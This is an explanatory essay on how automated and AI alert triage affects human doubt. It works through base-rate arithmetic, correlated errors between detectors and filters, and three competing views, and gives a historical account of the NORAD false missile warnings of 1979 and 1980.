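# Does automated alert triage weaken the human doubt that caught past false alarms?

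## Alarms, filters and the arithmetic of rare events

Alert triage is the sorting of alarms before a person decides whether to believe them and act. Hospitals use software to decide which scans a radiologist should read first, and companies use it to sort alerts for security operations centers, the teams that watch their computers for intrusions. Military writers discuss using it for missile warning, and *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) recounts that some expect AI to reduce both false warnings and missed attacks. People ask how triage software affects human doubt because of cases like the false nuclear warnings of 1979 and 1983, when officers on duty questioned the warnings and no one launched a missile in response.

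An alarm signals that an event that needs a response may be under way. A *false alarm* is an alarm with no real event of the kind it reports. A *miss* is a real event for which no alarm reaches the person who should act, either because the detector raised no alarm or because something later in the process dropped it.

Designers can reduce missed events by accepting more false alarms, or the reverse. Most detectors measure something that varies by degree, so someone has to choose the threshold at which the alarm sounds. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, simulated an aid for subway baggage checks that sorted images into four grades, from "Danger" down to "Safe". In the version that was right 80% of the time, 30 of every 100 images held a knife, a gun or another forbidden item. If only "Danger" counts as an alarm, the aid catches 17 of the 30 items and raises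 5 false alarms. If "Warning", the next grade, also counts, it catches 24 items and raises 14 false alarms. Adding "Possible safe" raises the totals to 28 items and 30 false alarms. Moving the threshold never improves both figures at once; improving both takes a better detector or more evidence. In intensive care, the threshold also affects timing. *Correlating data from different sensors to increase the positive predictive value* notes that with a higher threshold the alarm sounds less often, but later in a patient's decline.

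The *base rate* is how often the real event occurs among all the cases monitored. Almost a third of Zhou's images contained something dangerous, but in most places where people rely on alarms the base rate is tiny. It strongly affects the *positive predictive value*, the share of alarms that are true. With "Danger" and "Warning" both counted as alarms, 24 of Zhou's 38 alarms were true. If one bag in 10,000 held a forbidden item, about one in 2,500 alarms from the same aid at the same setting would be true.

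### A worked example

Suppose a far better detector has 99% sensitivity (it sounds for 99% of real events) and 99% specificity (it stays silent for 99% of uneventful readings), and the event is present in 1 of every 10,000 readings. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) uses these figures for a medical test. The one real event will almost certainly set off the alarm, but so will 1% of the 9,999 uneventful readings, or about 100. The person on duty gets about 101 alarms per 10,000 readings, and about 1% of them are true.

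In general, write *b* for the base rate, *s* for the sensitivity and *f* for the false alarm rate, meaning the share of uneventful readings that set off the alarm (here 1%). Then:

positive predictive value = (*b* × *s*) / (*b* × *s* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

When *b* is very small, the term containing *f* dominates the formula. Axelsson applied the formula to a small computer network that produces a million log records a day, 20 of them traces of an intrusion. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be true. Cutting its sensitivity to 70% would lower that share only to 58%. With every intrusion still caught, a seemingly low false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 would lower it to about 2%.

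Suppose an engineer adds an AI filter after the 99% detector, and the filter passes 95% of the true alarms and 10% of the false ones.

| Per 10,000 readings, with one real event | Detector alone | Detector and filter, independent errors | Detector and filter, false alarms fully shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| True alarms | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| False alarms | 100 | 10 | 100 |
| All alarms | 101 | 11 | 101 |
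| Positive predictive value | 1.0% | 8.6% | 0.9% |
| Real events missed | 1% | 6% | 6% |

If the errors are independent, the filter cuts the number of alarms the person on duty has to look into from 101 to 11, about ten of which are still false. It also raises the miss rate from 1% to about 6%. Of the 100 real events in a million readings, the detector alone misses one, and the detector with the filter misses six. That would probably be too many in computer security. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, put the usual limit for a filter in live use at under 2% of real attacks suppressed, because a false alarm takes some of an analyst's time, while the harm from a missed attack has no upper limit.

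The calculation is quicker in odds. Before any alarm, the odds of a real event are 1 to 9,999. An alarm from the detector multiplies them by 99 (99% divided by 1%), giving 1 to 101. A pass from the filter multiplies them by another 9.5 (95% divided by 10%), giving about 1 to 10.6. The positive predictive value of one stage is the base rate for the next, so the filter's task is easier than the detector's, though it may still be hard.

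The proportion of false alarms depends on how rare attacks are in the alert stream. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) cites measurements from a security operations center that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01% corresponded to true attacks. That is 1 in 10,000 even among events the detectors had already flagged. A classifier with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity, applied to those alerts, would still leave analysts with roughly 240 to 1,350 alarms a day, including 2 to 13 real attacks. In another 49% of the center's alerts, the software had correctly detected the activity it was built to find, but the activity had an innocent business explanation. As warnings of an attack these are false alarms too, but a more accurate sensor would not eliminate them, because telling them apart from attacks requires knowledge of the business.

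### Independent evidence

The middle column of the table assumes that the detector and the filter err independently, meaning that the filter is no more likely to err on a reading the detector got wrong than on any other. The calculation is correct if the engineer measured the filter's 10% on this detector's own false alarms, but it may be badly wrong if the figure comes from a test on ordinary readings.

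*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) sets out the limits on how often two checkers are wrong together. Two checkers with error rates of 10% and 5% will both be wrong 0.5% of the time if their errors are independent, but up to 5% of the time if the more accurate one errs only where the other does. The same reasoning gives the last column of the table. Both stages are wrong on about 0.1% of uneventful readings if their errors are independent, and on about 1% if every reading that causes a false alarm in the detector also passes the filter. In that worst case, a pass from the filter gives almost no information. The person receives as many alarms as before and misses more events, and both stages agree on every false alarm.

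*Independent evidence* is evidence whose errors do not share a cause with the alarm's errors. For example, a loose electrode can make a healthy heart look as if it has stopped, but it does not flatten the blood-pressure trace from a separate catheter, so a nurse who checks that trace has independent evidence. A second program that analyzes the signal from the same electrode does not provide independent evidence, even if its code is very different.

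At least for language models, using different suppliers is also a weak guarantee of independent errors. Gorbett and colleagues had pairs of models judge the same true and false claims and examined the models' internal activity for signs of which claims each accepted. With one method of reading that activity, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors, which suggests that the problem may not fade as models improve. Neither study tested alarms, so the overlap in errors between a given detector and a given AI filter would have to be measured in each case.

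A human checker can also make the same errors as the machine. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, modeled an operator and an automatic alarm as two detectors observing "partially correlated noisy channels". An operator who can look only at the display that triggered the alarm adds less than one who can also check by telephone. Their analysis also showed that the alarm threshold that works best for the machine alone is not the best one for the machine and operator together. Designers should therefore account for the operator's workload and checking habits when they set the threshold.

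### Suppressing, ranking and assessing

The filter described so far only drops alarms. Triage software also ranks alarms or attaches a judgment to them, and these methods leave the person with quite different things to look at.

**Suppressing** removes an alarm before it reaches anyone, so the person sees a shorter queue. The dropped alarms may survive in a log, but nothing prompts anybody to open it. Security teams did this by hand long before they had AI, by writing exceptions into their detection rules. In one case that Dhananjeyan and Kumaran describe, a rule raised an alert whenever something deleted the scheduled tasks of Windows Defender, Microsoft's antivirus program. Defender's own upgrades kept setting it off, so a maintainer excluded deletions by machine accounts. The exception was sensible, but the rule has no date or condition for reviewing it. Over nine years, maintainers of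 a large public rule collection added exceptions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times, and an estimated 86.7% of exceptions were still in force after three years. Such an exception leaves even less behind than a filter does, because the rule never creates the alarm and there is no entry to reopen.

**Ranking** changes the order in which the person sees alarms and removes none. American rules define a class of radiology software that is limited to this. The regulation, as reproduced on the legal website FindLaw, states that the device "does not remove cases from a reading queue" and bars it from pointing to a particular spot on the image. According to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) *Product Classification* entry for these devices, the software passes on only the ranking or notification from its analysis. The radiologist therefore still reads every scan, without a machine's marks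 on it. The FDA authorized the first product in 2018, for a type of stroke, according to *Applying queueing theory to evaluate wait-time-savings of triage algorithms*.

A mistake by ranking software causes delays. In a queueing model from the FDA, patients whose scans the AI marks as positive wait less than they would under first come, first served, and patients whose scans it marks as negative wait longer. The second group includes the sick patients the AI missed. In a hospital, a radiologist eventually reads their scans. But a security team with more alerts than it can review may never reach the bottom of the list, and then a low rank has the same effect as suppression.

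**Assessing or recommending** leaves the alarm in view and adds an opinion, which can be as simple as Zhou's grades. Newer systems use language models to investigate an alert and return a verdict, which *HESP* (2026) defines as the cause of the alert together with the supporting evidence. The person sees more than before, but the software selected much of it. *HESP* gives the example of a sudden rise in failed logins and web errors. This looks like an attempt to break in with stolen passwords, but it could also come from an authorized security scan or an administration page left open to the public internet. A lookup of the sender's address may return "malicious", which fits several of these causes. Reading the page's settings would quickly confirm or rule out the open page, but an investigator will do so only with that possibility still in mind. If the software's investigation leaves it out,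 the analyst will receive a tidy report that lacks the deciding fact.

Products combine these functions. *CORTEX* (2025) describes AACT, a system that learns from analysts' past actions, closes alerts it classes as harmless and escalates those it classes as critical. Unless somebody reads the closed alerts, classing them as harmless has the same effect as suppressing them.

### Doubting an alarm and doubting a silence

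Skepticism here means being willing and able to withhold belief in a machine's output until one has checked it against other evidence. Ability matters as much as willingness, because an officer who doubts an alarm can do little to check it without a second sensor and the time to consult it.

A person can doubt an alarm that sounds, or doubt that a silent alarm means all is well, as when a nurse checks on a pale patient although the monitor is quiet. The same person can be prone to one kind of doubt and not the other. Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, made a matching distinction about trust, between *compliance*, which is acting when the alarm sounds, and *reliance*, which is carrying on as normal when it does not.

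In the worked example, checking the detector's alarms means looking at about 101 of every 10,000 readings. Checking for events it missed means looking at the other 9,900 or so, each of which has about a one-in-a-million chance of concealing a real event. Checking them all would be hopeless and, for most purposes, pointless. The filter can also miss events, because it drops about 90 alarms per 10,000 readings. If the detector's and filter's errors are independent, about 1 in 1,800 of those dropped alarms is real, which is more than 500 times the rate among readings that never set off the detector. A team with an hour to look for missed events should check a sample of the dropped alarms, provided that the system keeps them and lets people look.

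Several terms describe how checking fails. *Alarm fatigue* is a slower, weaker or absent response to alarms after exposure to many false or unimportant ones. The *cry-wolf effect* is the loss of trust in an alarm because of its earlier false alarms. Michels, Gilbert and colleagues (2025) treat it as part of the same process in *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*. *Automation bias* is giving a machine's output more weight than the available evidence warrants. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two forms of it, acting on wrong advice and overlooking a problem that the machine did not flag. *Complacency* is checking an automated system too rarely because it has usually been right.

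General distrust of machines is different from the doubt that catches false alarms. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), a study of military cadets, defines algorithm aversion as distrust that comes too early, before people have fairly considered the output. *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010), a paper about how people guard against misinformation from one another, describes vigilance as the opposite of blind trust but compatible with trust. It gives the example of walking down a crowded street, where people trust strangers not to collide with them but still casually watch where the strangers are going, and pay closer attention when someone behaves oddly.

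Distrust and skepticism are easy to confuse after the fact because most alarms are false, so anyone who disbelieves them is usually right. An operator who dismissed every alarm from the detector in the worked example without looking would be right about 99 times in 100 and would miss every real event. Correctly calling a false alarm is therefore weak evidence of skepticism. It is more informative to know what else the person checked before deciding, and whether a real attack would have looked different there.

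## Three views of what automated triage does to human doubt

Most writers on automated triage want someone to be able to recognize and reject a false alarm, but they disagree about what makes a person able to do so. Some hold the *erosion view*, that software placed between a person and the signals gradually weakens the person's doubt. Others hold the *overload view*, that the problem is the number of false alarms, and that filtering should give people back the time they need to judge. A third group holds the *system view*, that one person's doubt matters less than the sensors, procedures and military doctrine around that person, so the effect of AI depends on where in the system it is used.

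Many of these writers start from the night of September 26, 1983, when Oko, the Soviet Union's missile-warning satellite system, reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly told army headquarters that the system had malfunctioned.

### The erosion view

The argument is older than today's AI. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, where computers were replacing manual control. Designers who thought the operator unreliable automated whatever they could, then left the operator to monitor the automatic system and take over if it failed. Bainbridge argued that automation makes both monitoring and taking over harder.

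Vigilance experiments have shown that even a highly motivated person cannot monitor a display effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Designers therefore add an alarm, but then someone has to notice when the alarm stops working. Operators stop checking equipment that has worked acceptably for a long time. Requiring them to keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

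Taking over from automation requires knowing how the process behaves, which people learn by running it and forget when they stop. Bainbridge reported a concern in 1983 that automated plants relied on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would lack those skills. The person taking over also needs to know what the plant is doing at that moment. Manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to find out, but someone who must act suddenly has to decide with minimal information.

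Checking a computer's decisions is harder still. Engineers install the computer because it can weigh more factors than a person, and faster, so nobody can follow its decisions as it makes them. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", asking which decisions the operator should accept if human judgment was not good enough to make them.

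Recent writers apply much of the same reasoning to missile warning. Nazir and Imtiaz (2026), in *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, start from Petrov. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, an article for the Arms Control Association by a retired American general, warns that AI may give leaders "false confidence" in their information. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, argued against the use of AI in nuclear decisions in CSIS's *PONI Live Debate* (2025), an event at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. Together with Bainbridge's paper, their case runs as follows:

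1. People caught past false alarms because they had the means to doubt them. Petrov understood how Oko worked and how it could fail, he was afraid of nuclear war, and he had time to think (Nazir and Imtiaz). He also knew that a real surprise attack should involve far more than five missiles (Scharre).
2. AI takes away the understanding. An official who reads that a launch is "94 percent probable", according to a model whose reasoning nobody can reconstruct, is in a much weaker position than Petrov (Nazir and Imtiaz).
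3. AI puts processed conclusions in place of raw signals. Leaders may not even know that AI shaped what they are reading, because it can enter through intelligence reports and conventional weapons systems outside the nuclear chain of command (Shanahan).
4. AI takes away the time. Militaries are building systems to shorten the interval between detection and decision (Nazir and Imtiaz), and in a crisis there may be no time to ask how AI influenced a recommendation (Shanahan).
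5. Software that performs well in peacetime earns trust, then fails in a crisis because nobody had data from a nuclear war to train it on (Scharre).
6. People who stop checking lose the skill to check, and their successors never acquire it (Bainbridge).
7. Therefore a person can keep formal authority over the decision while losing the practical means to doubt the machine.

People are less able to check automated triage when it is opaque, when signals are missing or when they are rushed, and they are less willing to check it when they trust it too much. Training might correct that misplaced trust, but it cannot supply missing signals or time.

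Some of these premises are conditional. Scharre accepted that AI whose workings people could truly understand would change the situation completely, though he thought it a long way off. Bainbridge had similarly argued that if people must monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to make them by methods and at a speed that people can follow, even when a faster method exists. Otherwise an operator who disagrees with the result cannot find the step where the disagreement begins.

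Bainbridge also observed that operators who deal with alarms all day get plenty of practice in thinking about the process, so the most successful automated systems, which give them less of that practice, may need the greatest investment in training. By the same reasoning, when triage filters out false alarms, people get less practice in working out why an alarm was false.

### The overload view

People in hospitals had the opposite complaint, that too many alarms were reaching them. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, warned in *Joint Commission Alert Medical Device Alarm Safety in Hospitals* (2013) that the constant beeping of ventilators, heart monitors and other devices was causing alarm fatigue and putting patients at serious risk. A review of intensive care, *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*, describes a "patient safety paradox",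 in which equipment meant to make patients safer endangers them when its alarms are excessive or poorly managed.

*Alert Fatigue*, a primer from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), attributes the fatigue to the large number of alerts, most of which have no clinical consequence. Clinicians should ignore most of the alerts, but AHRQ explains that they then ignore the critical ones as well.

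Overloaded people can also trust their tools too much. Ndichu and colleagues describe three ways in which security analysts cope with a long stream of low-value alerts. They write blanket rules to suppress them, skim the list by severity, or rely too heavily on the severity score a tool has assigned. Analysts save time by not checking, whether they dismiss a whole class of alerts as false or believe the tool's score.

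The overload view therefore rests on these premises:

1. Where real events are rare, a detector sensitive enough to catch them will produce mostly false or unimportant alarms.
2. Checking an alarm takes time and attention, and people have a limited supply of both.
3. When alarms exceed that supply, people stop judging them one by one. They ignore them wholesale or do what the machine indicates.
4. Software can remove many of the needless alarms or move them down the list.
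5. People will spend the time they recover on examining the alarms that remain.
6. Therefore triage restores the conditions for doubt.

The arithmetic of rare events supports the opening premise, which few people on any side dispute. Those who hold the erosion view mainly disagree with the prediction about recovered time. They expect people to trust the filter and check less, or their managers to give them more work.

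Some advocates of clinical alarm management call for filtering by means other than AI. *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue in intensive care*, an interview study with nurses, recommends automated classification and ranking, thresholds that change with circumstances, and a command center where trained staff screen alarms from several wards. Bedside nurses would then depend on colleagues to filter alarms, and could call them to ask why they had forwarded or dismissed one.

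Ndichu and colleagues define alert fatigue using three quantities that a security team could measure. These are the share of alerts on which nobody reaches a decision, the share of harmless alerts that analysts call malicious, and the loss of accuracy during a shift, Δ*Q*(*t*) = *Q*(0) − *Q*(*t*), where *Q*(*t*) is the analysts' accuracy *t* hours after they start. By their definition, fatigue sets in when at least one of the three exceeds what the team can tolerate. If the overload view is right, a good filter should lower all three.

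The survey also contains a problem for the overload view. Filters often learn from analysts' past decisions, and Ndichu and colleagues warn that decisions made by tired analysts may contain the biases the software is supposed to correct. If overload has damaged analysts' judgment, a filter trained on their records could learn to dismiss the attacks they were too tired to notice. Ndichu and colleagues also concede that when software suppresses or ranks alerts without reasons analysts can understand, analysts may trust it too much or too little.

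In missile warning, the case for AI is mainly about speed. Sarah Mineiro, Scharre's opponent in the CSIS debate, said a response is due about 25 to 30 minutes after an intercontinental missile is launched. She argued that software that identifies the missiles and calculates their flight paths sooner will "expand the decision space" and give the human more time to think about consequences. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, an article for the London think tank Chatham House, expects that faster analysis could give leaders more time to decide and to de-escalate. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, which presents both sides of the argument, adds that people with more time are more likely to reason slowly and deliberately than to make a snap judgment.

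A hospital filter saves time by leaving staff fewer alarms to answer, whereas in Mineiro's argument the time comes from processing the same alarm faster. Evidence about tired nurses would therefore not by itself show that she is right. Her argument also assumes that leaders will keep the extra minutes rather than act sooner. Nazir and Imtiaz expect militaries to act sooner, and Shanahan quotes the head of US Strategic Command telling senators in March 2025 that the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate decision-making". Scharre argued that if leaders receive an algorithm's prediction a few minutes earlier but do not know whether to trust it, they may gain only more uncertainty.

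Messmer's support is cautious. She warns that AI might report an attack when there is none, that operators might lack the time or information to challenge it, and that there is little data from nuclear crises to train it on. Bainbridge accepted part of the overload view. She thought that people needed artificial help to notice rare events quickly, "if necessary even alarms on alarms", but that a mass of flashing red lights would confuse them. She also found that people were impressive problem solvers but became less effective under time pressure.

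### The system view

Pavel Podvig, an analyst of Russia's nuclear forces, doubts that either side is focusing on the right issue. In *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), he writes that having a human in the loop "does not really guarantee anything". His evidence is that American officers gave weight to a display of random numbers even though their sensor data showed no attack. He thinks people already make nuclear decisions using computer-processed information, and that adding AI may change only the degree.

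Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, reaches a compatible position through nuclear strategy. Lin is more worried about AI itself than Podvig is, but argues that nobody can judge its risks in nuclear command without considering a country's weapons, command arrangements and doctrine. Their premises fit together like this:

1. Operators work through checklists and procedures, and in an emergency the checklist easily wins over personal judgment (Podvig).
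2. The assumptions behind the checklist also shape the judgment. Officers who expect an attack at any minute will interpret ambiguous data accordingly (Podvig).
3. A person whose only information comes from one system has no basis for evaluating it, even with full authority to say no (Lin).
4. The harm from a false alarm that everyone believes depends on what the country's forces do next (Lin).
5. Therefore AI may be harmless in one place and very dangerous in another, and the number of humans in the loop does not reveal which.

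Podvig gives an example of how assumptions can defeat doubt. After one of the 1980 alarms, a report to the US Senate raised the concern that an enemy might feed stray data into the warning system to confuse its operators. If officers expect such a trick, signs that would otherwise suggest a broken machine begin to look like part of an attack.

Lin describes a fully automated chain that starts with satellite and radar data and ends with a confident recommendation to a national leader. This chain satisfies the requirement for a human in the loop, but Lin finds it "hardly reassuring" because the leader knows only what the AI reports. The promise to keep humans in the loop is also vague about whether it covers assessing warning data or only deciding to launch.

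Where the AI is placed also affects whether independent evidence can expose a false alarm. Under *dual phenomenology*, the rule that two types of sensor using different physics should confirm a missile attack, radar operators can contradict a false alarm from an infrared satellite. An AI that sorts the satellite's reports leaves that check intact, but one that merges satellite and radar data into a single score could remove it unless people can still see the two sources separately.

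How much the human check matters depends on a country's launch doctrine. Under *launch on warning*, a country may fire its missiles when sensors indicate an attack, before any warhead lands, to avoid losing them on the ground. Lin notes that a country without vulnerable missiles in silos would have less reason to do this. A false alarm would then be less dangerous, whether or not AI had produced it. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* adds that countries confident that enough of their weapons would survive a first strike have less reason to take risks with AI, while vulnerable ones may find automation more tempting. If so, the countries most likely to rely on AI warning may be those that would risk the most by waiting for confirmation.

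Podvig qualifies his conclusion with a "maybe" and still considers it vital to keep humans in the loop. He says Petrov apparently reasoned that nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles, and he thinks an operator who cannot reason that way would be of little help. He also suggests that the officers of 1980 might have done better if their checklist had included an option like "I don't trust this thing". In the erosion view, doubt is something a person brings to the job, but Podvig's suggestion implies that an organization can also write permission to doubt into its procedures.

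### Where the views part

Each of the three views can be right about some places. A hospital ward, for example, might have too many alarms before it installs a filter and too little checking afterwards. But the views do conflict on some questions that evidence could help settle.

The three views differ on how past false alarms were caught. If the erosion view is right, someone's understanding of the machine should have been decisive while the available data were still consistent with an attack. If the system view is right, the decisive evidence should have come from another sensor or command center, or the country's doctrine should have allowed time to discover the error whatever the duty officer thought. Supporters of the overload view rely less on these cases, but they would expect people to do better when they had few alarms and time to examine them.

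A filter might not have recognized the historic alarms as false. Scharre argued that an AI in Petrov's place would have done whatever its training had taught it, without his knowledge of the wider situation. Lin predicts that an AI combining all the American warning sensors would "almost certainly" have taken the alarm of November 1979 for a real attack, because a training tape had supplied realistic attack data. The overload view depends on filters recognizing false alarms of this kind. If a filter had classified one of the historic alarms as real, the person on duty would have had to overrule both the warning system and the filter.

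The overload view implies that people respond worse to real alarms as false ones accumulate, and better when someone removes the false ones. But Bainbridge's point about practice suggests that people who rarely handle alarms may handle them badly. A useful study would compare groups that receive different proportions of false alarms, and record both how quickly they respond and how well they tell real alarms from false ones.

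People who hold the erosion view expect operators to check a filter less as its record improves, until they miss its rare mistakes. Those who hold the overload view expect operators to use the time saved to check the remaining alarms more carefully. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* proposes that people trust a new technology too much at first, then too little after it disappoints them, and finally about as much as it deserves. The article argues that too little trust can also do harm, if leaders disregard software that has correctly exposed a false warning. Even so, it suggests that slightly too much distrust might be useful in missile warning, as a hedge against automation bias.

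Finally, the views differ on whether designers should add *productive friction*, a deliberate delay, check or demand for effort meant to improve a decision. Nazir and Imtiaz favor "default-to-delay", in which unusual inputs slow the system down automatically. The overload view gives a reason to reserve friction for a few important decisions, because when people have more alarms than they can check, each extra step on one alarm takes time from another. On the system view, a delay is worth having if new evidence can arrive in that time and doctrine allows people to wait.

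## What exposed the false attack warnings at NORAD in 1979 and 1980

Between November 1979 and June 1980, equipment at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) sent out four false warnings of a Soviet missile attack. Officers at American command posts rejected all four, mainly because they could also see sensor data that had not passed through the faulty equipment. On June 3, 1980, the command posts recognized the warning as false within minutes but took 32 minutes to stand down.

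### How warnings reached the command posts

Two US senators investigated the warning system after the last of these alarms. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), described how satellites and radars sent data to computers, which analyzed them for four command posts: NORAD's post inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado; the Strategic Air Command (SAC) post in Nebraska, which controlled the nuclear bombers; the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon; and a Maryland backup for the Pentagon.

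In a real attack, infrared satellites would detect the heat of the missile motors shortly after launch. Radars would then track the missiles, first those launched from submarines and, several minutes later, the intercontinental missiles, which take about 30 minutes to arrive. The dual phenomenology rule uses both kinds of sensor because other things in the atmosphere and on the ground can look like a missile motor to an infrared satellite but give a radar nothing to track.

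Every sensor sent its data to NORAD, which passed its analysis to the other three posts. The satellites and Pave Paws, a radar for detecting submarine-launched missiles, also sent data directly to those three posts. A duty officer at SAC or the Pentagon therefore had two displays of a submarine attack, one directly from the sensors and one processed by NORAD. The direct feed was probably meant to save time, since submarine-launched missiles would arrive soonest and could destroy the command posts. The three posts received only NORAD's analysis of data from the radars that tracked intercontinental missiles.

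When the data suggested a threat, or were merely ambiguous, the posts conferred by telephone. These conferences had three levels, and Hart and Goldwater counted how often each took place from January 1979 to June 1980.

| Conference | Who joined | Purpose | Times held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile display | Duty officers at the command posts | To decide whether the data showed a threat to North America | 3,703 routine, 147 on possible threats |
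| Threat assessment | More senior officers, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | To judge the threat and start protecting forces | 4 |
| Missile attack | All senior officials, including the president | To deal with a threat that persisted | 0 |

Routine conferences alone averaged almost seven a day, and the officers discussed a possible threat about twice a week. Hart and Goldwater attributed this frequency to the satellites, which had to be sensitive enough to detect every launch. Every routine conference followed either a real physical signal or a change staff had made to the sensors.

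Faults in the computers and communication lines were a separate and much rarer source of false data. NORAD officials guessed that these faults occurred two or three times a year, but nobody kept records of them before June 1980. Duty officers therefore practiced explaining odd sensor readings every day but had little practice recognizing false attack data caused by these faults.

Sensor readings triggered two of the four threat assessment conferences. On October 3, 1979, a radar at Mount Hebo in Oregon reported a missile launched from a submarine. William Odom, then military assistant to national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, recorded in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979) that the Pentagon called him about it at four in the morning. The radar indicated "with high confidence" that the missile would land 150 nautical miles off the Oregon coast. According to the National Security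 Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), Odom told Brzezinski that the call had made him wonder how to spend the four or five minutes he had left.

The cause was hard to establish even afterwards. Two days after the warning, Odom (1979) reported in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch* that a Soviet object falling out of orbit was looking less likely to be the cause, partly because the radar's software should have recognized one. A year later, Hart and Goldwater nevertheless gave a falling rocket body as the cause.

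The conference of March 15, 1980, concerned four real missiles that Soviet forces had launched from the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, in a training exercise. *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980) explained that one missile's possible paths included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The other two conferences, in November 1979 and June 1980, were about missiles that no sensor had detected.

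### November 9, 1979

On November 9, 1979, a simulated Soviet attack appeared on NORAD's live warning display, and the system automatically sent it to command centers in the United States, Canada and Britain. In a memo to President Jimmy Carter that Odom forwarded, *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), Defense Secretary Harold Brown wrote that NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the attack was false, so they began the procedures for a mass raid. An officer at the Pentagon called a threat assessment conference.

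In less than a minute, officials at SAC and the Pentagon noticed features of the warning that a real mass attack could not have produced. Brown credited the direct lines from the sensors for this. At NORAD, inconsistencies began to appear after about a minute. The display showed more than 200 submarine missiles on their way, but the radars had detected none of them and the satellites showed no launches, though both were working normally. The conference judged the warning false less than six minutes after the first alarm, and nobody called a missile attack conference.

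Other accounts give different timings. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* states that the test data ran on the live system for three minutes, and that eight minutes passed before NORAD expressed confidence that no attack was under way. Brown may have timed the conference's judgment, while the Foundation may have timed NORAD's formal assessment.

The accounts also differ on how far the response went. Ten fighters took off, and so did the airborne command post from which a president would direct a nuclear war, without the president aboard. Brown told Carter that nobody had raised the alert level of any nuclear forces. But Kimball (2019) writes in an article for the Arms Control Association that American bomber and missile forces went on full alert. Brown had firsthand reports, but he also had an interest in reassuring the president.

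The simulated attack entered the system after the sensors, so it could not make the radars and satellites appear to detect missiles. Anyone who looked at the sensor displays therefore had independent evidence of whether an attack was under way. Wright (2015) writes in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that there was "no mistaking the signatures" of an all-out attack, which may be true of the NORAD display taken alone.

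The rule of dual phenomenology protects against an error in one type of sensor, but neither type had made an error on this occasion, so the rule helped less directly than one might expect. The officers needed another way to see what the sensors had reported. A second type of sensor might have been of little use to SAC or the Pentagon if its data could reach them only through NORAD's computer.

Brown's explanation did not satisfy everyone in the White House. Notes in the Office of the Historian's *National Security Policy* record that Carter wrote on the memo that the alarm was "a serious mistake" and that he should have heard of it immediately. David Aaron, Brzezinski's deputy, called the account an "unbelievable fuzzy-ball" and complained that nobody could tell from it what had happened.

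#### The wrong tape

This alarm occurred while NORAD was using software that simulated a Soviet attack to test a new computer system, called 427M. The simulation somehow got onto the regular warning display. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded a training tape into the computer by mistake, which the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls a distortion. The newspaper version has lasted, and Lin, for example, refers to a training tape when arguing about how an AI would have handled the alarm. A State Department briefing for NATO allies said that part of a test tape had been transmitted accidentally, but did not say that an operator had picked the wrong tape.

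Nobody established exactly how the data crossed over. After four months of investigation, NORAD's commander, General James Hartinger, wrote to the head of the Air Force that the investigators could not reproduce the failure (Hartinger, 1980). He left open whether the cause was human error, computer error or both. If one person had loaded the wrong tape, better training might have been enough to prevent a repeat, but the live warning computer was also used for testing.

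#### The telephone call

The best-known story about these alarms comes from the memoirs of Robert Gates, who worked on the White House staff at the time and later ran the CIA. In his account, which the Archive quotes, Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning and told him that about 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. Brzezinski was convinced the United States had to hit back, and asked Odom to confirm that SAC was launching its planes. Odom called again and said the number was 2,200. One minute before Brzezinski planned to call Carter, Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches.

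The date of this call is in doubt. The Archive and Global Issues' *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019), which is a copy of Kimball's article, both place it on November 9, 1979. But the version on the Arms Control Association's own site dates it to June 3, 1980. Gates's mention of exercise tapes fits November. The hour fits June better, because that alarm began at about 2:26 a.m. in Washington. So does the number 2,200, which resembles the figures on the displays that night. Odom's documented call at four in the morning, about the Oregon radar, shows how easily someone could later confuse these nights.

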